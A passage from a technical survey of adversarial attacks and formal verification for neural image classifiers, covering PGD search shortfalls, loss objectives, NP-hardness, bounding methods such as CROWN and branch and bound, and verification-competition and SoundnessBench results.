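If the margin changes by at most a constant times the distance moved, a run can reduce it by at most that constant times the straight-line distance between its start and its end. Successive steps in opposite directions cancel, so a long run may end close to where it began.

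The measurements fit this account. During the attack, gradients on the supervised network had a size of about 0.6, and the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one). On the network trained by reinforcement learning, the size was about 0.1 and the cosine about −0.2.

The first bound is too loose to explain why the attack failed. With a step size of 0.3, 250 steps and gradients of size 0.1, its first term alone allows the loss to rise by 7.5. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above ln 10, or about 2.3, is enough to guarantee a mistake, because the correct class then has a probability below one-tenth and some other class must have a higher one. The bound also assumes that the gradient changes gradually, but in a ReLU network it jumps where units switch on or off.

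Slow ascent doesn't show that the maximum is low, because both bounds apply only to points along one path, while M is the maximum over the whole ball. In the small example, the gradient is zero at every step of a run that starts at δ = −0.5, so the run gains nothing, even though M is 1.

Zou and colleagues' figures show how large the shortfall was. They also ran PGD in ℓ∞ balls, using the same scale of pixel values. Changing each of the 3,072 coordinates by at most 16/255 moves a point a straight-line distance of at most 3.48, so that ℓ∞ ball lies entirely inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 3.5. The table orders the attacks by the largest straight-line distance each allowed.

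| PGD attack | Farthest distance | Accuracy, supervised | Accuracy, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 1.74 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| ℓ2, radius 2 | 2 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| ℓ∞, radius 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| ℓ2, radius 3.5 | 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% |
| ℓ2, radius 7 | 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% |

At radius 3.5, the ℓ2 search failed to fool the network trained by reinforcement learning on 65.52 per cent of the images, while the ℓ∞ search, restricted to the same ball, failed on only 4.18 per cent. Zou and colleagues say that the sign update works better because it doesn't depend on the gradient's size. That can't be the whole reason, because the ℓ2 update doesn't depend on it either. The sign update also gives every coordinate an equal share of the step.

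Zou and colleagues also found the mistakes by using gradients from another network. They computed displacements on the supervised network, in the ℓ2 ball of radius 7, and applied them to the one trained by reinforcement learning. The second network's accuracy dropped to 8 per cent. Adding adversarial training to the reinforcement learning raised this to 31 per cent. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone makes misclassified inputs harder to find but doesn't remove them. They still consider this a practical benefit, since many evaluations rely on PGD. It is a drawback for anyone trying to estimate M, because L falls while M stays high.

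Durgule also found that the progress of a search poorly predicts its result. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves, and their successive gradients agreed in direction to a similar degree.

### Climbing the wrong function

The input with the highest cross-entropy need not be misclassified. A search that climbs this loss instead of the negative margin can therefore move away from misclassified inputs, even on a simple function. Consider a linear classifier with three classes and one input coordinate δ, where −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1. The correct class always scores 0, rival class A scores −0.05 + 0.15δ, and rival class B scores −2 − 1.9δ.

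| δ | Rival A | Rival B | Cross-entropy | Negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.00 | −0.1 |
| 0 | −0.05 | −2 | 0.74 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −3.9 | 0.75 | 0.1 |

The classifier makes a mistake only when δ is above 1/3, where A's score exceeds the correct class's. At δ = 0, moving left raises B's score so quickly that the cross-entropy increases. A search from the given input therefore goes to δ = −1, where both rivals score close to the correct class but neither exceeds it. That point also has the highest cross-entropy in the ball. A search that starts above about 0.29 goes right and finds the mistake, but if the program then keeps the restart with the highest cross-entropy, it discards that result in favor of δ = −1.

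Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, explain why the same loss can suit training but mislead a search. The classification error is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Cross-entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is never below this error, because whenever the classifier is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most one-half and the loss is therefore at least 1. Training lowers this upper bound, which forces the error down once the bound is low enough, but a search that raises the bound doesn't necessarily raise the error.

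With two classes the problem disappears, because cross-entropy then always rises with the negative margin. With K classes and natural logarithms, a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means the answer is correct, a loss above ln K means it is wrong, and a loss between the two can occur with either a correct or a wrong answer. The upper limit of this uncertain range is about 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

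The remedy is to run a separate search for each rival class j, maximising z_j − z_y, its score minus that of the correct class y, and then keep the largest result. In the example, the search for A ends at δ = 1 with a difference of 0.1, and the one for B ends at δ = −1 with −0.1. The larger difference is positive, so the classifier can be fooled. Robey and colleagues prove that if each search finds its true maximum, this procedure finds a misclassified input whenever one exists. The proof holds for any classifier, but it does not cover the gradient searches used in practice, because they may not find those maxima.

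Running a separate search for each rival class can also beat a single search on the negative margin, even though the margin is the right objective. The negative margin is the highest rival score minus the correct class's score, so it can have a valley where one rival's score overtakes another's. Gowal and colleagues give a three-class example in which one rival's score rises relative to the correct class's as the input moves left, and the other's rises as it moves right. Only the first can exceed the correct class's score. Half of the random starts lead the search to the right, so two restarts succeed 75 per cent of the time. In a more extreme version they succeed 25 per cent of the time. One search for each rival succeeds every time, because the difference between each rival's score and the correct class's is a straight line with no valley.

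Gowal and colleagues repeated the comparison on a million random three-class linear classifiers. When a mistake existed, two restarts of the gradient search on the margin found it 96.16 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 92.39 per cent when only one rival class could win. They point out that a good classifier tends to have few rival classes that can win, so this failure is most likely on the models people most want to test.

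For a classifier that is linear throughout the ball, they prove that one search per rival always finds the true maximum. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and the results depend on how close to linear they are. With the same number of gradient computations, Gowal and colleagues obtained these accuracies, where lower means a stronger attack:

| Network | Ordinary PGD | One search per rival |
|---|---|---|
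| CIFAR-10, trained by Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with another method | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, trained by Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The differences are small, and on the more rugged MNIST network the order is reversed. But even a small difference in the shortfall can change how models compare. On ImageNet, a network with extra denoising layers looked more robust than a standard one under ordinary PGD, but the two looked equally robust under searches aimed at particular wrong classes. Each ImageNet image has 999 wrong classes, so Gowal and colleagues targeted only those with the highest scores. Targeting two was enough to beat ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation.

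Robey and colleagues tested their version on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks available. With 30 steps and no extra restarts, it came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, which used more steps, five restarts and four different attacks. One of those four also aims at particular rival classes, and when they ran it alone for 30 steps, it did as well as their version or very slightly better on every network. The choice of objective therefore seems to account for most of the result.

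Neither cross-entropy nor the margin is the best objective on every network, and combining them can help. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that robust accuracy was 1.05 percentage points lower on average when the attack used both in the same run than when it used one. A likely reason is that a point where the search gets stuck on one objective may not be a local maximum of the other.

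### Limits on any efficient search

Better gradients and objectives can't remove the shortfall on every network, because the exact problem is NP-hard. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) extends earlier work by Katz and colleagues to show that, for ReLU classifiers, even deciding whether the ℓ∞ ball around an input contains any input with a different label is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but an efficient method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

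Their proof starts from one of these problems, 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false. Each condition has three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the problem is to decide whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. Marro and Lombardi show that a ReLU network can compute such a formula, so that an input that changes the label exists exactly when some assignment meets all the conditions. An efficient attack that always found such an input when one existed would therefore solve every 3SAT problem. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments. Perhaps only one meets all the conditions, and the network can give the same output for all the others.

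Deciding whether the ball around a point contains no misclassified input is coNP-complete. Any misclassified input in the ball is a short proof that one exists, but nobody knows of a kind of proof that is always short when the ball contains none.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can plant a misclassified input close to every ordinary one, and nobody who can only query the network can find any of the planted inputs in a feasible amount of time.

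These are worst-case results. Unless every NP problem has an efficient solution, any efficient search must fail on some networks, but the theorem does not show that training produces those networks. Marro and Lombardi chose the networks in their proof to encode formulas, without considering how likely such networks are in practice. A theorem about typical networks would need assumptions about the data and the training method, and such theorems are rare. The maximum is easy to find in some special cases, such as linear functions.

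How well gradient searches do on ordinary networks therefore has to be tested by experiment. Marro and Lombardi compared seven attacks with an exact method on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, measuring the distance from each image to the nearest input with a different label. The best result from the seven attacks overestimated this distance by between 2.04 and 4.65 per cent on average. In a ball whose radius fell between the true distance and the estimate, the attacks would have missed an input with a different label. The typical error was small, but the exact method only works on small networks like these, and the attacks may do worse on larger ones.

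## How to bound or compute the true maximum

A gradient search supplies only L, so limiting the shortfall takes an upper bound U from a different kind of computation. The cheapest methods use a few numbers per layer, while the most expensive consider every combination of ReLUs that could be on or off. The example function from the earlier sections serves as a test for all of them. With y₁ = max(0, δ) and y₂ = max(0, −δ − 0.75), it is

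V = 0.5y₁ + 4y₂, for −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1,

and its true maximum is M = 1, at δ = −1.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant K limits how steep a function can be: for any two inputs p and q, |V(p) − V(q)| ≤ K‖p − q‖. No point of the ball is farther than ε from x, so

U = V(x) + Kε.

The example's steepest slope has size 4 and V is 0 at the centre, so U = 4. This is four times the true maximum, because the formula allows for the steepest slope all the way from the centre to the edge, but V has that slope only over the last quarter of the distance.

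Nobody can read K off the graph of a large network. A common substitute multiplies the layers' own constants:

K = ‖W_L‖ × … × ‖W₁‖,

where L here counts the layers and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W can lengthen a displacement. ReLUs never lengthen one. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The example's first matrix has the rows 1 and −1, so its norm is 1, and the output row (0.5, 4) has norm 4.5. The product gives U = 4.5, slightly worse than before because y₁ and y₂ never rise together. In a deep network the product can be enormous. On the other hand, K doesn't depend on x, so one calculation serves every input.

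### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a range for every number in the network, starting from the ball. If a layer's inputs have midpoints m and half-widths r, its outputs lie between

σ(Wm + b − |W|r) and σ(Wm + b + |W|r),

where |W| is W without its minus signs and σ is a ReLU or any other function that never decreases. The upper end of the last range is U. (The output layer has no σ.)

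In the example, y₁ lies between 0 and 1. The input to y₂ runs from −1.75 to 0.25, so y₂ lies between 0 and 0.25. Therefore

U = 0.5 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.5.

Computing the ranges takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It gives the same loose bound as in the earlier example, because the ranges don't record which δ produced each value.

### Linear relaxation

Linear bounds preserve that record by expressing the limits on each ReLU in terms of the input. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and if l ≥ 0, it is always z. Otherwise the ReLU is undecided, and two straight lines enclose it:

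αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

For y₁, l = −1 and u = 1, so y₁ ≤ 0.5(δ + 1). For y₂, l = −1.75 and u = 0.25, so y₂ ≤ 0.125(1 − δ). Substituting both into V gives

V ≤ 0.25(δ + 1) + 0.5(1 − δ) = 0.75 − 0.25δ.

The right-hand side is largest at δ = −1, where it equals 1.0, so U = M. This also suggests evaluating V at δ = −1, which gives 1, so L = 1 and the shortfall is zero.

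The CROWN family of verifiers applies this to deep networks by working backwards from the output, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial. V starts as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. For an upper bound, the verifier replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each that has a negative weight with its lower line. It then substitutes the previous layer's formula for z and repeats the process until only the input remains. The result is a bound V(x+δ) ≤ a·δ + b that holds throughout the ball, and under the ℓ∞ norm

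U = b + ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|).

One such pass takes about as much compute as a gradient. But the verifier must first find l and u for every ReLU, and to get tight values it has to run the same procedure on each neuron in turn.

The choice of α can matter a great deal. Consider the tent-shaped function

T(δ) = max(0, δ + 1) − 2·max(0, δ), for −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1,

which rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at δ = 0 and falls back to 0. Only max(0, δ) is undecided, and its weight is negative, so its lower line αδ applies. This gives T ≤ 1 + (1 − 2α)δ. If α is 0 or 1, U = 2, but if α is 0.5, U = 1, the true maximum. A version called α-CROWN searches for good values of α by following gradients. Such a search can get stuck just as PGD can, but the consequences differ. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search leaves U too high and never makes it false.

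### Why bounds loosen with depth and radius

Interval bounds get looser with depth even when every ReLU is on. Suppose each layer turns two numbers p and q into p + q and p − q. Two layers turn them into 2p and 2q, so the true ranges double. Interval arithmetic doubles the ranges at each layer, so it quadruples them over two layers. After ten layers, the computed ranges are 32 times too wide. Linear bounds are exact here because the q terms in (p + q) + (p − q) cancel.

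Undecided ReLUs loosen linear bounds too. At z = 0, the upper line lies above the ReLU by −lu/(u − l), which is r/2 if z ranges from −r to r. A larger ball widens these ranges and leaves more ReLUs undecided. In the example with ε = 0.7, y₂ is off throughout the ball, and even the interval bound is exact, at 0.35. With ε = 1, y₂ is undecided and the interval bound is 50 per cent too high. Loose bounds on one layer give the next layer wider ranges and more undecided ReLUs, so the bounds get looser with depth.

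The bound also depends on how the network is written. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs are undecided for a given property. The new network computes the same function, so M is unchanged, but the property becomes harder to prove.

### The limit on relaxing one layer at a time

Some looseness remains however well a verifier chooses the lines. Let a and b range from −1 to 1, and let

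G = max(0, a + b) + max(0, a − b).

The true maximum is 2. Both a + b and a − b range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU is at most half its input plus 1. Adding these two upper bounds gives a + 2, which is at most 3, so U = 3. No tighter convex bound exists for either ReLU on its own, so the excess comes from bounding them separately when both depend on the same a and b.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues studied how much this matters in practice. They proved that a large family of verifiers, including CROWN and the dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues, cannot give tighter bounds than the best convex relaxation of one layer at a time. They computed that best relaxation by solving a linear program for every neuron, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time.

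The table gives some of their results on the robust error of MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the percentage of test images for which the network misclassifies at least one point in the ball around the image. PGD gives a lower bound on it, and a relaxation gives an upper bound. The exact method is mixed-integer programming, described below, with a time limit of one hour.

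| Training | Radius | PGD | Exact method | Best relaxation | Faster relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37 | 53.37 to 94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |
| Against PGD | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| On a relaxed bound | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

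For the network trained against PGD, the exact method proved that the robust error is at most 34.37 per cent, while the best relaxation could prove only a bound of 61.59 per cent. So on at least 27 per cent of the images, the network was safe but the relaxation could not prove it. Replacing the faster relaxation with the best one closed only a small part of the gap. The exception is the last network, which was trained to lower a relaxed bound directly.

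Salman and colleagues also compared distances on ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the MNIST networks trained normally or against PGD, the nearest misclassified input that PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times as far away as the radius the relaxations could certify. They stressed that their result covers only relaxations of one layer at a time. Methods that split the problem into cases, or relax several ReLUs jointly, can do better.

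### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides the ball into parts and bounds each part separately. The overall bound is the largest of the results:

U = max(U₁, U₂, …).

To check whether V stays within a limit c, the verifier can drop every part whose bound is at most c and divide the others again.

Splitting the example at δ = 0 makes even interval bounds exact. On the left half, y₁ is 0 and y₂ is at most 0.25, so U₁ = 1.0. On the right half, y₂ is 0 and y₁ is at most 1, so U₂ = 0.5. The overall bound is 1.0, which proves the limit c = 1.2. The original interval bound of 1.5 was too loose to prove it. For c = 0.8, only the left half needs more work, and evaluating the function at its left edge finds the violation.

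The verifier can split the input range, as here, or a ReLU. Splitting the range works well with few inputs. Li and colleagues describe a rule that picks the coordinate for which |aᵢ| times the width of the range is largest, where aᵢ is its slope in the linear bound. For an image, halving every coordinate once would create 2³⁰⁷² parts, so verifiers usually split undecided ReLUs instead, with one branch for "on" and one for "off". Splitting both ReLUs of G gives four cases:

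| a + b | a − b | G | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2a | 2 |
| on | off | a + b | 2 |
| off | on | a − b | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The overall bound is now 2, the true maximum, which no relaxation of one layer at a time could reach.

The bound for a branch has to account for the branch covering only part of the ball. In the branch of T where δ ≥ 0, T is exactly 1 − δ. Maximising this over the whole ball gives 2, at δ = −1, which is outside the branch. Adding βδ with β ≥ 0 keeps the bound valid in the branch, because δ is not negative there. With β = 1, the bound becomes 1 everywhere. β-CROWN adds a term like this for every split and tunes the multipliers β along with the slopes α.

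The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. According to Li and colleagues, it usually starts with PGD, since a counterexample would settle the question. If the attack fails, it computes a linear bound without splitting, and if that is inconclusive, it starts branch and bound. It keeps searching for counterexamples inside the parts, where they may be easier to find. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of parts at the same time. This makes the search much faster, but k undecided ReLUs can still require 2ᵏ branches.

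### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming describes the network exactly as a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU that is always on or always off needs no such variable. An undecided ReLU y = max(0, z) needs one binary variable s, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

If s = 1, these constraints force y = z, and if s = 0, they force y = 0. A general-purpose solver then maximises V over all the variables together.

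The example has two binary variables. V reaches 0.5 with only y₁ on and 1 with only y₂ on, and it is 0 with both off. Both cannot be on, since that would require δ ≥ 0 and δ ≤ −0.75. The solver therefore returns an upper bound of 1.0 and the input δ = −1, where V attains that bound.

The solver first lets s take any value between 0 and 1, which reproduces the upper line of the linear relaxation, and then branches on s where necessary, so it doesn't normally have to try every combination. If time runs out, it returns the best input and bound found so far, which give a range like those Salman and colleagues reported. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

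These solvers also use cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude impossible combinations without excluding any real input. In G, the two ReLUs together never exceed a + 1, although the separate lines allow a + 2. Adding this constraint lowers U from 3 to 2 without splitting. α,β-CROWN now includes cutting planes in its bounds, so it can pass the one-layer limit in two ways. In 2025 its developers also added a method that removes parts of a branch already known to be safe and tightens the ranges l to u in what remains. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' own estimate that the method can cut running time by more than half on one kind of control problem.

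### What verifiers can handle now

α,β-CROWN ranked first of seven tools in the 2025 competition, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It won again in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in that year's main track, or 94 per cent, counting both proofs and counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92 per cent, while PyRAT solved 79 per cent and NeuralSAT 78 per cent. Developers at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

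The overall figure flatters the field somewhat, because almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases). Without them, α,β-CROWN's share is 91 per cent. Results on individual benchmarks vary more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 100% |
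| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network has only 18 problems, and in some of them only one pixel can change. The transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to relax than ReLUs, and their designers had removed the images that a simple linear bound could settle. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems were filtered in a similar way.

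A test without such a filter used six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and reached no answer on 5 per cent of them. On the worst of the six networks, it reached no answer on 14 per cent.

The competition also shows how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then linear bounds with tuned slopes, without any splitting. It solved 46 per cent of the main track. On the aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons and five inputs, it proved 54 properties, compared with 139 for α,β-CROWN. Part of the difference may be due to hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

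### When the program is wrong

The mathematics above assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, consecutive numbers just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart. If M and U are both 1.00000004, the program stores U as exactly 1 and wrongly reports that V never exceeds 1. To avoid this error, a verifier can round every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT's developers say the tool remains sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

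Rounding can also make different software disagree about an input close to the limit. In single precision, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1, so the order of addition matters. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, so a correct proof may apply to a slightly different function from the one the computer runs.

Ordinary bugs are harder to bound. In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong results or for missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate had 955, and its developer attributed many to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. We can't tell from these totals how many were false proofs. Even α,β-CROWN had one penalty, which lost it first place on SoundnessBench, a benchmark its own team had proposed.

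False proofs also go unpenalized when nobody can refute them. SobolBox, another entrant, samples the ball, searches near the most extreme values and may report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such answers unsound. On a benchmark of image generators, it was penalized twice and credited with nine proofs, including at least one that α,β-CROWN could not produce. That answer earned credit because no tool had a counterexample.

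The same weakness makes the transformer results hard to interpret. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, reported 123. ACT may have been right every time, but a program that always answered "holds" would have earned the same score, because the designers had discarded nearly all images with known counterexamples and no tool found one in the competition.

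Running a search alongside a verifier partly checks the verifier's upper bound, U. If the search finds a value L > U, the bound must be wrong. ACT includes a check of this kind on sampled inputs. This can catch only errors large enough to put U below a value the search reaches. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to write out its proof, so that a separate program can check every step.

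## How far searches miss, and how to tell

Some researchers measure shortfalls directly by using networks small enough for an exact solver, and others by training networks to contain a mistake at a place chosen in advance. Gradient searches appear to work well in the first kind of experiment but very poorly in the second.

### Small networks with exact answers

Marro and Lombardi measured distances instead of values. For about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they measured how far the image was from the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. For each dataset, they trained each of three small network designs in three ways: ordinarily, against PGD, and against PGD with an extra loss on the ReLUs. They searched for the nearest input with a different label using six published attacks and random noise, and kept the closest result. They then computed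 the exact distance under the ℓ∞ norm with a mixed-integer programming solver. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate, thorough attack settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Average overestimate, faster settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Images with an error below 1/255, thorough settings | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| Examples without a proven exact answer | 11.95% | 16.30% |

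An error of 1/255 is one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The faster settings took about eight hours on a desktop computer and did about as well as the thorough ones.

If V is the negative margin and attacks overestimate the distance to the decision boundary, they also underestimate M for any ball whose radius lies between the true distance and their estimate. In such a ball, M is at least 0, but the maximum they find is below 0.

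The percentage errors in distance don't carry over to the maximum M, because the shortfall in M depends on how quickly M grows with the radius. In the small example, V = 0.5·max(0, δ) + 4·max(0, −δ − 0.75), V reaches a limit of 0.45 at a distance of 0.8625 on the left and 0.9 on the right. A search that only climbs to the right therefore overestimates the distance by 4.3 per cent, about as much as the attacks did on MNIST. But in the ball of radius 1, the same search returns 0.5, half the true maximum of 1. When M is close to 0, as it is for the negative margin near the boundary, a percentage shortfall has no useful meaning.

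The error in robust accuracy depends on how many images have a true distance below ε but a distance found by the attacks above it. Suppose the true distances are spread evenly between 0 and 2ε, and the attacks overestimate each one by 4 per cent. They then miss the images whose true distance is between about 0.96ε and ε, which makes the robust accuracy about 2 percentage points too high.

Marro and Lombardi's averages may make the attacks look better than they are, because they exclude examples on which the solver could not prove an optimum, and those may be hard for attacks too. The networks were also small, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48 to 56 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly.

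The errors were small and predictable. When a straight line was used to predict the exact distance from the one the attacks found, its average R² (the share of the variation it explains) was 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct the estimates. But fitting it requires some exact distances, and a good average fit doesn't rule out a large error on one input.

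Marro and Lombardi also tested smaller pools of attacks. A pool of three well-chosen attacks had an R² of 0.988 on MNIST and 0.935 on CIFAR-10, and dropping FGSM and random noise from the full pool made almost no difference. They conclude that the choice of attacks matters more than their number. They published all the exact and approximate results as a dataset, UG100, so developers can compare a new attack with the true optimum.

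### Planted counterexamples

The networks in SoundnessBench, by Zhou and colleagues, sort lists of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers into two classes. Each network comes with 20 inputs, and the balls around them, of radius ε = 0.2 or 0.5, don't overlap. In each of ten balls, Zhou and colleagues planted a counterexample near a corner of the cube, where every coordinate differs from the centre's by at least 98 per cent of ε.

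The training loss has two parts. The first pushes the wrong class's score above the correct one's at the planted point, and drops to zero once the lead reaches 0.01. The second is adversarial training on all 20 balls, in which PGD searches each ball for bad inputs and the network learns to classify them correctly. The two parts conflict because adversarial training tends to correct errors like the one at the planted point.

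Two techniques made the combination work. Capping the lead at 0.01 kept the planted mistake small. Zhou and colleagues tested one network design in four settings, and with the cap, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten planted points stayed hidden, compared with at most 1.2 with ordinary cross-entropy. They also trained on the inputs that PGD had found in the last 300 passes through the data, because correcting the newest mistakes tended to bring back old ones. When they used only the inputs from the latest pass or the last ten, no planted point stayed hidden.

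After training, the networks misclassified all 260 planted points. Zhou and colleagues then attacked every ball with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of PGD of 5,000 steps each, or up to five million gradient steps per ball. They discarded the 54 planted balls in which an attack found a counterexample, which left the 206 in the benchmark.

The hidden points lie very close to the decision boundary. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distance from a hidden point to the nearest correctly classified input was 2.6×10⁻⁴ and 7.3×10⁻⁴. The first network has 25 inputs and a ball of radius 0.5, so a cube that extends 2.6×10⁻⁴ in each direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the ball. The misclassified region may be longer in some directions, but a random start is still very unlikely to land in it.

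α,β-CROWN did find some of these points on the two networks with sigmoid units (smooth S-shaped functions in place of ReLUs). It found counterexamples in an average of 65 per cent of cases when it split the input range, and in none when it split units. The average is rough because one of the networks has only a single case. Still, the result suggests that searching small parts of a ball can succeed where searching the whole ball fails.

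The benchmark caught three verifiers reporting false proofs. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported proofs for balls that contained planted counterexamples on networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each patch of numbers with its mean. Both computed their bounds with the software package auto_LiRPA, which wrongly treated the distance between neighbouring patches as always equal to their width. The package's developers have fixed the error. The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, reported false proofs for 19 of the 20 planted cases on two small vision transformers and for all ten on another network. Marabou's developers suspect a problem with an external solver but have not found the cause.

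α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used the same faulty code, so their agreement did not rule out an error. The benchmark could also miss smaller bugs. When Zhou and colleagues deliberately made the two verifiers skip random branches, no false proof appeared until the verifiers skipped about 40 per cent of the branches.

SoundnessBench is consistent with Marro and Lombardi's results. Marro and Lombardi used networks that hadn't been trained to defeat the search and averaged over test images, so they measured a typical error. Zhou and colleagues trained their networks to defeat the search and kept only the cases in which it failed. PGD could have a small error and still fail in the same ball. Suppose the planted point is the nearest mistake, at 0.98ε, and the nearest one PGD can find is at 1.05ε. PGD then overestimates the distance by only 7 per cent but misses the mistake inside the ball.

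### Checks when nobody knows the answer

On a large network, several checks that take little compute can show that L is too low. For instance, if another method reaches a value v above L in the same ball, L is below the maximum by at least v − L.

**More steps and more restarts.** If doubling the number of steps still raises L, the runs were too short. If L is flat from the first step, the gradient may be zero, which is easy to check by counting its zero entries. If L rises and then levels off, the runs may be caught in the cycles that Doldo and colleagues found.

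Durgule recorded similar loss curves on two networks whose robust accuracies at radius 0.2 were 8 and 68 per cent. This is weaker evidence against relying on such curves than it seems, because Durgule recorded the losses at radius 0.1, where the accuracies were 73 and 75 per cent. The curves matched the accuracies at that radius but did not show the gap at 0.2.

A curve of L against the number of restarts flattens for any function. If the restarts are independent, each is equally likely to be the best, so the last of 100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of beating all the others. Many restarts in a row without improvement are therefore normal, even when M is far above L. The spread of the results is more informative. If only one run in 100 reached the best value, the search may well have missed other rare peaks.

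A larger ball around the same point contains the smaller one, so the true maximum M can't fall as the radius grows. If a search finds 0.8 at radius 0.1 but only 0.6 at radius 0.2, it falls short by at least 0.2 at the larger radius. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read voting ballots, found this kind of failure on one network, where a standard attack did not grow steadily stronger as the radius increased. On two other networks, rounding had reduced the gradients to zero, and a modified objective solved the problem.

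At a large enough radius, we know how far a successful attack must lower accuracy. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.5. The ball around every image then contains the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. The classifier gives this grey image one label, so every image of another class has a misclassified input in its ball. With ten equally common classes, the true robust accuracy is therefore at most 10 per cent, and an attack that leaves accuracy at 40 per cent has failed to find misclassified inputs that exist.

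**Random search.** A gradient search that does worse than random sampling with the same number of evaluations has a problem, because gradients should help. In the small example, 20 random points have a 72 per cent chance of including one with a value above 0.5, while a 20-step gradient run from a random start gets above 0.5 only one time in eight. Random sampling covers the interval well when there is one coordinate, but it covers almost none of the search region when there are thousands, so beating it in that case is weak evidence that a gradient search works.

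**Points from elsewhere.** An input found on one network can be tested on another. Zou and colleagues did this with displacements from a supervised network. If such points give a higher value than a search that uses the network's own gradients, those gradients are probably misleading. Points from smaller balls, earlier versions of the network and other attacks are also worth trying, because testing each one takes only one evaluation.

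*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) argues for automating such checks because written guidelines had not been enough. It points out that 13 defences published after the guidelines still overstated their robustness.

### Planting a maximum to test the search

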